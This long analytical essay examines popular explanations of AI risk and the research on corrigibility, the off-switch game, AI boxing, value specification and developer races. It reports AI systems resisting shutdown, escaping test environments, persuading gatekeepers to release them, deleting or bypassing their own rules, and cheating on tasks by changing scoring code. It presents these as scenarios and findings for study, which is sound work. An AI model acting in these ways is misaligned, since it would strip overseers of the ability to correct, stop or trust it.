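When Urban published, researchers already had a word for an AI that wouldn't resist being switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. The paper was presented at a workshop in Texas in January 2015, the month of Urban's posts, but MIRI had announced it the previous October. As Thorstad restates its conditions, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety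 measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and keeps itself correctable as it changes.

It is hard to get all of this from a system that maximises a score. Suppose the pi machine gets one point per digit and expects to score two hundred trillion. If shutdown scores zero, it will try to keep the button from being pressed. If shutdown scores three hundred trillion, it will press the button itself or frighten people into pressing it. Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which sets the score for shutdown equal to whatever the machine would otherwise have expected, so that it has no reason to prefer either outcome. But an indifferent machine also has no reason to look after the button, and might dismantle it for a slight gain if it could use the parts for something else. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014),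 no proposal had yet met all the conditions, "leaving this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open".

The other result the explainers could have used is more hopeful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what a human values but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

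Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20, and suppose she knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the human blocks the action only when it would hurt her. The robot keeps its off switch working for the same reason a person might ask a friend before throwing out the friend's old papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any robot that is unsure whether its action would be good or bad, as long as the human chooses rationally. The pi machine has no such doubt, so it learns nothing about the value of a digit of pi when someone reaches for its switch.

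The result weakens as people make more mistakes. If the human in the example chose wrongly a third of the time, waiting would be worth only 4, the same as acting. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, a 2% error rate would be enough to make it go ahead without her. Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, but a designer can't simply make it very unsure of everything, because it would then be too inefficient to be useful.

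The original paper also acknowledges a limitation. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Carey (2017) raised a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. The theorem assumes that the machine's uncertainty is about the right things. Carey imagines a machine that can take a cautious action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that the machine doesn't know. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The machine then scores the risky action above the cautious one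 whatever the human's preferences are, so nothing she tells it changes its choice, and it ignores her order to shut down. This happens and does harm 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in all the other cases combined.

If the switch works regardless of what the machine has calculated, the human can expect to gain 0.9. This too fails if the machine can get around the switch. Carey's objection applies only to machines with errors, but those are the machines that off switches are for. He concludes that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button".

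None of the three core texts mentions corrigibility or the off-switch game. Urban's omission is understandable, since the corrigibility paper was only three months old. Alexander had more time, but shutdown isn't among the four research problems at the end of his FAQ, which include how a machine could learn human values and how it could prove that its goals will survive when it rewrites itself. The off-switch paper appeared in November 2016, two months after his FAQ.

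Piper could have cited both papers, and several of her sources were related to them. She quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, cites Rosie Campbell of the Berkeley centre that supported the work, and devotes a paragraph to MIRI. She also quotes a 2018 review of the field, which comments on the absence of public policy. This was probably the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which describes three ways to make machines accept shutdown: making them indifferent to it, making them behave as if it will never happen so that they never prepare for it, and making them uncertain, as in the off-switch game.

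All three replies would have been better with one sentence explaining that a machine that simply maximises a score will tend to resist being switched off, and that researchers were trying to design machines that wouldn't. That is more accurate than Alexander's "No". None of this research had solved the problem, but the failed attempts would have been better evidence of its difficulty than the example of a spider.

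### The boxing dilemma

Alexander's sceptic describes a serious box. Researchers would keep the machine off the internet, give it no speakers, and let only carefully trained people talk to it. Security would be like that in the underground rooms where the Centers for Disease Control studies dangerous viruses. Alexander first replies that humans can't tell whether this would be enough, just as lions couldn't work out whether nuclear weapons are possible. He then supposes that it is enough, and imagines the superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave.

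He calls the result "possibly safe but definitely useless". People build a superintelligence because they want something from it, such as a cure for cancer. If they ask for a cure and it gives them one, they will mass-produce a chemical it designed and inject it into millions of people, which gives it a way out of the cave. If they never ask, there was no point in building it, and sooner or later a less careful team will build another.

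The dilemma is more convincing than Urban's version, in which the machine gets out by means nobody can imagine. He guesses, for example, that Turry might send out signals by moving its own electrons in patterns. Alexander's argument only requires that people use the machine for its intended purpose. Piper doesn't discuss a sealed system. She expects companies to connect their systems to the internet because it is a rich source of training data and because the systems will make money there, for example on the stock market.

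Alexander's own comparison suggests a middle way, though. The virus laboratory is useful even though the viruses never leave it, because it produces papers and vaccines that people check before using. Researchers write those papers, but anyone using a boxed superintelligence would have to rely on information from the thing they were guarding against. How dangerous that is depends on how much information comes out and how well people can check it.

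The machine's keepers could severely limit how much information it sends out. If they allow only yes-or-no answers, each answer can carry one of two messages, and the machine can't send out a copy of itself that way. But the information adds up, and twenty answers are enough to pick out one of about a million possibilities. Even one answer can do harm if the question is whether a drug is safe.

Checking is more promising, because some answers are much easier to verify than to find. A simple program can confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Mathematicians can check the digits of pi by calculating them again with a different formula. A cancer drug is harder to check, because trials would catch an ordinary poison but might miss a compound that a superintelligence had designed to cause harm ten years later.

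The dilemma holds for a full superintelligence whose answers people can't check, but it weakens as the machine becomes less capable or its answers become easier to check. Partial isolation could help a lot with a machine only slightly more capable than the people containing it. Alexander's conclusion is compatible with this, because he writes that no normal means of control can "entirely remove the danger", which is also true of most dangerous things people handle in laboratories.

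### Could it talk its way out?

Even a securely boxed AI could try to persuade the people around it. Urban expects persuasion to be a boxed superintelligence's "Plan A", because it could persuade an adult as easily as an adult persuades a four-year-old. Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill like any other and sees no reason why a superintelligence wouldn't have it. He thinks people are wrong to picture an AI as a nerd who is brilliant with technology but clueless about people. He points to Hitler, whose oratory helped him take over a continent, as a lower bound on how much harm a superhuman persuader could do. He also suggests that some pattern of buzzes and hums might put listeners into a trance, though he admits that this sounds silly to him.

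The usual evidence that an AI could persuade someone to let it out comes from role-plays that Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, though none of the three writers mentions them when discussing boxes. Yudkowsky played an AI in a box, and a volunteer who was confident that no AI could persuade him played the gatekeeper. They talked over text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by saying no until time ran out, and the AI's player wasn't allowed to offer real money or favours. Yudkowsky reported that the first two gatekeepers both let him out. He later played three more games for thousands of dollars, won one, lost two, and then stopped.

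The gatekeeper's task sounds so easy that it is striking anyone lost. If one human can talk another out of a firm commitment in an evening, a much better persuader with months to work should do at least as well. But five games with volunteers are very little evidence. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether what worked in the game would also work on a real guard. The gatekeepers knew that opening an imaginary box would hurt no one. A real laboratory could also require several people to agree to a release, rotate them, and keep anyone with the power to release the machine from speaking to it. And Yudkowsky lost two of the five games, so some people do manage to keep saying no.

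A guard who refuses every request for release would defeat this kind of persuasion, but the boxing dilemma would remain. Someone would still have to decide whether to use the cancer drug, and the machine could sway that decision instead.

### The replies in 2025 and 2026

Later work on the off-switch game has mostly clarified its conditions. *Human Control* (2023) lists assumptions under which a machine of this type can be relied on to shut down when it should, two of them demanding. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know everything the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that the robot will never disable its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, it finds that the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but that uncertainty doesn't guarantee it will. Even *The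 Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, makes an exception for agents that are unsure of their objective.

The argument behind the pi machine has also become more precise. Thorstad discusses a theorem, published by Elliott Thornley in 2024, about agents that choose consistently and don't care for its own sake whether they have tampered with their shutdown button. Whenever such an agent prefers what it expects from running on to what it expects from shutdown, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation because it is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent with any respect for human wishes will also care about disobeying. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks. This is a good reply, but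 only for machines that have picked up some concern for people, so the remaining disagreement is about whether people are likely to build machines like that.

One recent approach tries to remove an AI's reason to resist being switched off. In work that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple game-playing agents to do as well as they can in whatever time they have, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. A pi machine built this way would calculate quickly but have no preference between running for a month and running for a year, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown to gain the extra eleven months. Thorstad objects that such an agent picks at random between a short run and a long one even when the long run would achieve far more, and people often want a system to keep going until it finishes the job.

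Tests of real systems now provide some evidence. Thorstad reports that several leading language models often kept working past a shutdown notice, but that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance. Systems far less capable than a superintelligence can therefore resist shutdown, even without a single overriding goal like the pi machine's. Thorstad is right that this doesn't show the models would resist a clear order when the stakes were catastrophic.

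In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered the systems of real organisations. These incidents support the explainers' doubts about boxes, and they involved machines much less capable than the one in Alexander's cave. They don't settle whether a careful laboratory could build a box that an AI couldn't escape.

People still make the original objection. The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* responds to well-known sceptics under the line "Just turn the computer off, bro". Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, gave a newer reply on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He called the argument about goals nice but said a much nicer one now was that people wouldn't press the button, because companies' valuations depend on wide use of these systems and companies are building them into their infrastructure. Piper had anticipated part of this when she wrote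 that companies would connect their systems to the internet to make money. Leahy added that hobbyists around the world were running open-source models on their own hardware, which nobody else can switch off.

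## Won't a smart machine understand what we want?

The explainers describe a superintelligence that can manipulate researchers, design weapons and plan around every safeguard. The objection is that it could hardly do this without understanding people very well, so it would surely know that someone who asks it to cure cancer doesn't want to die in a nuclear war. A machine clever enough to be dangerous seems too clever to make such a stupid mistake, and people can probably outwit a machine that does make stupid mistakes.

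### The cancer cure

Alexander gives the longest reply, in the *Superintelligence FAQ*. His sceptic argues that computers only do what people command, so whoever owns a superintelligence just has to command the right thing. Alexander replies that nobody could list every step of curing cancer, because anyone who knew the steps wouldn't need the machine. He concludes that the programmers have to give it a final goal and let it choose the steps, such as experiments on how proteins fold.

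The machine then has to compare plans. Alexander supposes that work on protein folding is very likely to cure half of all cancers, and that genetic engineering is moderately likely to cure 90% of them. If "very likely" means 90% and "moderately likely" means 60%, the first plan cures 45% of cancers on average and the second 54%. The machine also prefers a quick cure to a slow one, so it judges each plan by how much cancer will be left, how soon, and with what certainty. Killing everyone beats any medicine on all three counts. A person would reject that plan because people weigh thousands of other things without noticing.

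The scenario's details are shaky, since the missiles at one base couldn't kill everyone and the fallout would give many of the survivors cancer. But a superintelligence could presumably find a more reliable method, so these flaws don't help the sceptic's case.

The sceptic next asks whether a superintelligence would be too smart to make this kind of mistake. Alexander agrees that it would know people wouldn't like the plan, but says it would go ahead because its makers programmed it to carry out a command that didn't mention what people would like. He compares this with contraception. People know that evolution gave them a desire for sex because sex leads to children, but they don't care and use condoms anyway.

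The analogy is better evidence than the cancer story because it describes something that really happened, but it has limits. Engineers can watch a machine and correct it, while nothing comparable could have corrected people before they invented contraceptives. Most people also still want children and look after them, so their desires overlap a good deal with what evolution selected for. And evolution resembles training more than programming, although Alexander uses it to explain a programmed goal.

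### Does the machine misunderstand, or not care?

In Alexander's contraception analogy, the machine knows what people meant but isn't moved by it, whereas in other passages it doesn't know. Directly after the analogy, he writes that computers do exactly what you tell them, "with no common sense" and no attempt to interpret what the instructions meant. Later he describes a rule against killing as one that the machine "doesn't understand or appreciate", and says that deciding what counts as killing may be a "genuinely hard problem" for a computer.

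Alexander himself suggests that a superintelligence might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with, and a machine that can do that can also understand "don't kill anybody".

When Alexander discusses the cancer cure, he seems to use "common sense" to mean the many things people care about, not the ability to follow a conversation. A machine without this kind of common sense would fully understand a request but give no weight to anything the request left out. This more charitable reading makes most of the passages consistent, but not the one about a rule the machine doesn't understand.

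The argument depends only on the claim that the machine wouldn't care what we want. If the problem were misunderstanding, it would shrink as machines became more intelligent, and a superintelligence would be the safest machine. But if a machine understands what we want and doesn't care, greater intelligence only makes it better at pursuing the goal it already has.

Someone has to give the machine its goal, and literalness matters if they do so before it can understand English, because it can't ask them what they mean. Alexander's remark about computers is true of a program at that stage, but he is wrong to apply it to the finished superintelligence.

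He put the point more clearly two years later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The post compares future superintelligences with other processes that pursue a single goal: evolution with reproductive fitness, capitalism with money, and politics with electability. He grants that both corporations and superintelligences would know that humans have complex values. Tobacco companies, for example, know that their customers want to live but sell them cigarettes anyway.

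### Asimov's laws and other rules

Alexander considers whether programmers could add "but don't kill anybody", or something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans. He argues that the machine would still prefer nuclear war and would treat the rule as an obstacle. Obeying the rule gives it a 50% chance of curing cancer within five years, while deleting the rule from its own program makes success certain today. If the programmers forbid it to reprogram itself, it installs a copy without the rule on another supercomputer. If they forbid that too, it looks for loopholes.

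A machine told not to kill anyone might release a deadly virus and argue that the virus did the killing. A stricter rule against causing anyone to die would block the virus but also the cure, because if the cure saves a million people, one of them will probably go on to murder someone, and the machine will have helped to cause that death. Alexander admits that this sounds like a "stoned freshman philosophy student", but no human judge would need the rule spelled out so carefully.

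The machine has a reason to delete the rule, or to make a copy without it, only if the rule is separate from the goal. Suppose the programmers put deaths into the goal itself, so that curing cancer scores 1 and each death the machine causes scores −1. The machine evaluates every plan by the goal it has now. A plan to delete the part about deaths and then kill everyone would score about minus eight billion, so the machine would have no reason to delete that part. Alexander should accept this, because he cites Omohundro's argument that machines will protect the goals they have.

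The goal is still hard to word correctly. Under this scoring, a drug that cured cancer but killed ten people through side effects would score −9, so the machine would do nothing. If the programmers gave it credit for lives saved, it might sacrifice some people to save others in ways that almost everyone would find horrifying. They could fix that too, but each fix depends on another judgement about what people value, and nobody has a complete list of those judgements.

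On Wait But Why, Urban worries about what would happen if people somehow agreed on a set of moral principles and successfully programmed a superintelligence to uphold them. Humanity would then be stuck with the morality of the 2010s forever, which might look as bad in a thousand years as the morality of the Middle Ages does now.

### "Just do what we want"

Alexander's sceptic then gives up on rules and tells the machine to cure cancer the way its programmer wants. Alexander replies that the quickest way to obey might be to manipulate the programmer into wanting a nuclear war. He sees the same flaw in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's idea that morality means maximising pleasure, which seems to recommend kidnapping people and stimulating the reward centres of their brains.

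Eliezer Yudkowsky had imagined a similar failure in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His Outcome Pump is a device that keeps resetting time until the user gets the outcome he specified. Its Emergency Regret Button is meant to prevent outcomes the user would regret, but the device only makes futures in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely. When the user makes a bad wish and reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes him before he can press it.

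Alexander's reply doesn't answer what the sceptic probably means. A programmer who asks a machine to do what she wants doesn't want to be brainwashed, so a machine that followed her wishes wouldn't brainwash her. The danger arises if her request gives the machine a different goal, such as "make the programmer approve".

Alexander partly concedes this. When the sceptic asks for a machine that follows what people want right now, with their brains unaltered, he answers "Maybe". He says that a proposal along these lines, called causal validity semantics, hasn't yet been shown to be disastrously flawed, but he worries that it might contain a flaw too subtle for any human to notice. It might also work and give the CEO of Google control of the world. The hardest problem he raises is turning the idea into mathematics that a program can use. The programmers couldn't debug it in the usual way, because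 a superintelligence with a faulty goal would try to stop them from finding or fixing the fault.

Urban quotes Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition and calls it the best attempt he has read about at setting the machine's goal. The machine would do what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. This avoids locking in the morality of one period, but it gives the machine far more to work out, and people couldn't easily check the result because they don't know what they would want if they knew more. Urban isn't excited about trusting humanity's future to a computer's interpretation of the proposal.

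Alexander's preferred solution is a superintelligence that understands human morality and believes in it. It would want to cure cancer without anyone telling it to, and it would refuse to help Vladimir Putin take over the world. But it might also decide that global warming was more urgent than cancer and refuse a good request. He acknowledges that people disagree about morality and that one bug could be disastrous. A bug would be especially bad in a machine that takes no orders, because the machine would also ignore an order to stop.

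People who design AI systems still face this choice. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill discusses whether AI systems should push people towards their better selves or do as people ask. He concludes, among other things, that superintelligent systems should be very risk averse. Risk aversion might have helped with the pi machine in Alexander's FAQ, which passes up a safe result to try for many more digits.

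### Urban's spider and Piper's video games

Urban relies on the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. He uses it mainly to answer the doubt that a superintelligent machine would find its old goal silly and adopt a more meaningful one. "Humans get 'over' things, not computers", he writes. The thesis also answers the doubt about understanding, because a machine could understand what people want without sharing their goals. Turry, the AI in Urban's story, knows people better than they know themselves, and uses this knowledge to predict how the engineers will discuss its request for an internet connection.

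Urban then lists other goals that go wrong. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, one told to keep them safe locks them in their homes, and one told to end hunger kills everyone. He imagines people screaming that this isn't what they meant, which would be useless because the machine already knows that.

But Urban isn't consistent either. Just before the list, he says that designers need to give a superintelligence a deep understanding of human values, but Turry already had that understanding and it didn't help. He also claims that a superintelligent version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would quickly lose its human-like qualities. That doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, which allows a kind superintelligence as easily as a cruel one. If Siri aimed to help people, it would have as much reason to preserve that aim as Turry has to preserve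 its interest in handwriting. Urban assumes that Siri's friendliness is superficial, which may be true, but he needed to argue for it.

Piper's wording is the most careful. In the copy on TheWAY, she says the problem is the gap between the instructions people give a system and the result they hope for. She adds that systems become very good at pursuing the goal they learned, which may not be the one their makers intended. This can happen even if the machine isn't obtuse and no one has written the goal down in words.

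Her examples come from a list compiled by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher. One program playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge found a bug that made a key reappear and used it to raise its score. In another game, a program scored almost a million points by triggering a glitch that the researchers couldn't explain.

These cases are real, unlike the cancer story, but they don't answer the objection. The Atari program didn't understand what cheating was or what its makers wanted. A sceptic can say that it cheated because it was stupid, and that a smarter program wouldn't have. To answer that, Piper would have needed an example of a program that knew its makers would object and cheated anyway, and in 2018 no program understood people well enough to be a good one.

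### The genie that knows

Alexander's better argument was already familiar on LessWrong, the forum where many of MIRI's supporters wrote. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had defended it there in 2013 in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who argued that if a machine can't understand an instruction to be friendly, it is too stupid to hurt anyone, and if it can, people only have to give it the instruction.

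Bensinger replies that the programmers first build a simple machine, which he calls a seed, and it later improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence could work out exactly what the programmers meant, but the seed can't, and the seed's goal determines what the superintelligence cares about. Telling the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers must also code that instruction in terms the seed can use. If they knew how to do that correctly, they would already have solved the problem.

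The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks this is incoherent. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he attacks stories about a "Maverick Nanny", an AI that sincerely tries to make people happy and therefore forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. People beg it to stop, and any sensible idea of happiness would count their protests as evidence against the plan. Loosemore argues that the machine could override them only if it treated its own conclusions as infallible. He thinks a machine that reasoned so badly about happiness would reason badly about other things too, and so would never have become powerful.

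A defender of Yudkowsky replied in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that the machine can hear its programmers' protests, understand that they now regard the goal as a mistake, and still pursue it because nobody programmed it to do what they intended. This doesn't require the machine to be certain about anything.

Whether Loosemore or the defenders are right depends on how the machine stores its goal. If the goal is a formula, such as the level of dopamine in human brains, the machine can understand happiness perfectly and still raise dopamine, because the formula doesn't include happiness. But if the goal refers to the machine's own concept of happiness, and that concept is as good as a person's, Loosemore is right that the machine wouldn't choose the dopamine drip. The defenders assumed something closer to a formula, which was reasonable when nobody knew how to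 give a machine a good concept of happiness.

Steven Pinker gave the objection its widest audience in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire people's brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He also argued that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. The first point works only against the claim that the machine would misunderstand what we want. The second is better, but Alexander's machine does balance conflicting goals. It competently trades speed against certainty without weighing human lives.

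### Did language models prove the explainers wrong?

Bensinger assumed that people would have to write a machine's goal before machines could understand what people meant. With language models, the understanding came first. By 2023, GPT-4 could usually interpret a clumsy request correctly, though it was far from superintelligent.

Matthew Barnett argued that this should change people's minds. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separates three problems that are easy to confuse.

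| Problem | What solving it would mean | Barnett's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The machine can predict what people value | MIRI never thought this would be the hard part |
| Specification | People have an explicit function they can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as a person would | MIRI expected this to be hard, and GPT-4 had come close |
| Caring | The machine acts on that function | Unsettled |

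Barnett's claim is about specification. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad and get a sensible, readable answer. As evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult, he quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, and called the scene pretty realistic. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail at a task like that.

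Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. In a comment under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the hard part is getting human values into a machine's preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes this harder. Better predictions don't solve that problem, he said, just as smoother ball bearings don't make a perpetual motion machine possible. Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI expected a superintelligence to struggle with such predictions, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be arguing with somebody else.

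The record partly supports both of them. Like Alexander, a MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes uses a rogue cancer cure and the contraception analogy to argue that understanding isn't enough. But Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language skills so early, and said that this changed some of their views. In 2010 Yudkowsky had also replied "Well said" to a commenter who thought "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The commenter's claim was wrong in any ordinary sense of "understanding".

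Barnett's criticism applies to Alexander, whatever MIRI believed. One of the research problems at the end of the FAQ is how to specify "human values" to a machine that is already smart enough to learn them. Alexander thought that turning "do what we want" into something a computer could use would be extremely difficult. People have since solved much of this problem by training a model on human writing and asking it questions.

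The commenters then argued about how much this helps. One said that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would call that progress on AI safety. Another replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the machine and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and advise it on every decision. This is a real advantage, but a third commenter pointed out that a better model of the world also makes bad goals easier to specify, so the benefit depends on whether good goals have become easier to specify relative to bad ones.

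How good the function has to be also depends on how many plans the machine searches. Suppose a model mistakenly approves a catastrophic plan for one in every million plans it rates. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly be fine, but a machine that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will find about a thousand of the model's mistakes and may well choose one. Barnett thinks it is unfair to demand better than human judgement now, when Yudkowsky asked only for the judgements in a person's own head in his old essay. He has a point about the essay, but the machine would still find the mistakes.

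Researchers have begun to use models roughly as Barnett describes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, finds that researchers increasingly let language models judge other models' answers instead of asking people. Most of the papers never define "values" and use preferences in their place, which can reduce a complicated judgement to a choice between two options. Learning which of two answers people prefer teaches a model something about human values, but a powerful machine would need to know much more.

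The dispute over whether a machine would care about what we want is harder to settle, because nobody can read a model's preferences directly and neither side had a test that the other accepted. Yudkowsky sees this opacity as a strong reason to be pessimistic about present methods. Others asked him how he knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't also share some of them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that several leading models sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by changing the code that scored their work. When METR asked them, the models could recognise that the user hadn't intended this. Piper had no such example in 2018 of a system that knows what people want and does something else. The example is modest, because the same kinds of model usually do what people mean. In the shutdown tests that Thorstad describes, clearer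 instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance, whereas Alexander's machine would have understood those instructions and ignored them.

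## Why would anyone build something so dangerous?

Someone can accept that a superintelligence might understand people and ignore what they want, but still doubt that anyone would build one. They may think that nobody would give a machine a harmful goal, that competent engineers would add safeguards, or that nobody would release a machine they couldn't control.

| Objection | Urban | Alexander | Piper |
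|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would give a machine a harmful goal | answered: Turry only has to write notes | answered: curing cancer is a good goal | answered: a machine might kill everyone in order to estimate a number |
| Engineers would add safeguards | answered: Robotica breaks its own rule | answered: rules, tests and boxes all have flaws | answered: a clever system could get around the off switch |
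| Nobody would release a machine they couldn't control | answered: competitors are close and Turry looks harmless | absent | answered: some developers will be less cautious than others |

All three writers answer the objection that nobody would give a machine a harmful goal by arguing that an innocent goal can be dangerous enough. Urban adds that an army could build a machine whose goal is to kill people, which would make the objection false, but he says experts don't spend their time worrying about that.

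Alexander gives the most thorough answer on safeguards, going through the obvious ones and looking for a flaw in each. He doesn't answer the objection about release, since his example of a careless twenty-first team is part of his argument about boxing. Urban and Piper answer that objection by arguing that competing developers may take risks that none of them would take alone.

### Robotica's broken rule

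In Urban's story on Wait But Why, all AI companies, including Robotica, follow a rule against connecting their AI to the internet. Robotica's engineers could keep to the rule by uploading samples of casual English to Turry by hand, though that would be slower and work less well. Instead, they persuade themselves to connect Turry for an hour because their competitors are close, an hour seems short, they can always disconnect Turry afterwards, and they think it is still far below human level.

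Only one of these reasons is about competition. The others are judgements that the risk is small, which a team with no rivals could also make. This makes the story more believable, because people who would never risk everyone's lives for a product launch do sometimes decide that a rule doesn't apply to a case that looks harmless.

The plot is weaker as evidence that competition causes disasters. Turry is already superintelligent when it makes its request, and presumably would have found a different request that persuaded a firm with no rivals. Competition should matter more earlier, when people are still deciding how long to spend on a machine's goal. Urban describes this stage after the story, guessing that developers who dream of money, awards, power and fame give their early systems a very simple goal, just to get them working, and plan to revise it later with safety in mind.

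He also thinks that a lead of only a few days could be enough to make the first superintelligence a permanent ruler, which Bostrom calls a singleton. If so, coming second is worth nothing, and careful people have a reason to hurry too. Urban writes that if a friendly machine came first, it could watch for dangerous ones and people would be in very good hands. A developer who believes this and thinks he is more careful than his rivals may conclude he has a duty to race them. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* includes this among the reasons a lab might have for building AGI, along with competition from China.

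### People who built what they feared

Alexander and Piper had real examples of people building something they feared, which are better evidence than any story, but neither writer used them or asked why those people were building it. Shane Legg, whom Alexander quotes on the danger, had co-founded DeepMind, which was trying to build general AI. Elon Musk, whose warning opens Piper's article, had helped to found OpenAI, which she later names as a major player in the field.

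Sam Altman is another example of someone who believed AI was dangerous but still chose to build it. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares quote this on the page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* and point out that he didn't mention the threat when he testified to Congress in 2023.

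Yudkowsky and Soares treat competition as only part of the explanation in their fuller account, *Making Sense of the Death Race*. An engineer may reason that if his lab closed, another would destroy the world anyway, so quitting would cost him a large salary and change very little. Musk said in 2025 that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant". But Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on optimism, habit, and the difference between saying the world may end and really expecting it. They also note that engineers now justify their work by saying China would otherwise get there first, which isn't the reason people gave when OpenAI started.

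Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of this is guesswork about other people's minds. If they are right, though, the explainers relied too much on competition as an explanation. A treaty that ended the race would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would not change the optimists' views.

### The twenty-first team

Alexander's argument in the *Superintelligence FAQ* requires only a growing number of teams, not a race. He points out that only about ten years passed between Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and ordinary laptops that played as well. If superintelligence spreads in a similar way, more and more teams will have to be careful. Piper likewise concludes, in the copy of her article on TheWAY, that people are "at the mercy of the least cautious actor".

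The effect is large even if every team is fairly careful. Suppose each of 21 teams independently has a 5% chance of a serious lapse. The chance that all of them avoid one is 0.95^21, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one lapse is about 66%. With 50 teams, it is 92%. To bring the figure for 21 teams below 1%, each team would have to reduce its risk to about one in 2,000.

A single team has little reason to reduce its own risk. By the same sums, eliminating it completely would lower the total only from 66% to 64%, and the team might lose its lead. If all 21 teams cut their risk to 1% each, the total would fall to 19%, but each team would do even better if the others cut their risk and it didn't.

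The 66% depends on the assumption that lapses are independent, and on every team being equally careful. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one serious lapse |
|---|---|
| 21 teams, each with an independent 5% risk | 66% |
| 21 teams that all rely on one safeguard, which has a 5% chance of being flawed | 5% |
| 20 teams with a 1% risk and one with a 60% risk, all independent | 67% |
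| The same 20 teams, after someone stops the reckless one | 18% |

Real teams aren't independent. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and copy each other's methods, so they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. This makes at least one lapse less likely if the 5% figure is accurate, but the figure could also be wrong for all twenty teams at once, however careful they are, for example if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

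Teams also react to each other. A team may skip a safety check after seeing a rival succeed, or add one after a rival's small accident scares it. An accident can prompt this caution only if people survive it and are still able to respond.

The third row of the table is closest to Alexander's story, and it suggests a remedy he doesn't discuss. If most of the risk comes from one team, a government can remove most of the danger by finding and stopping that team. Stopping any one team would achieve almost nothing if all of them were equally risky.

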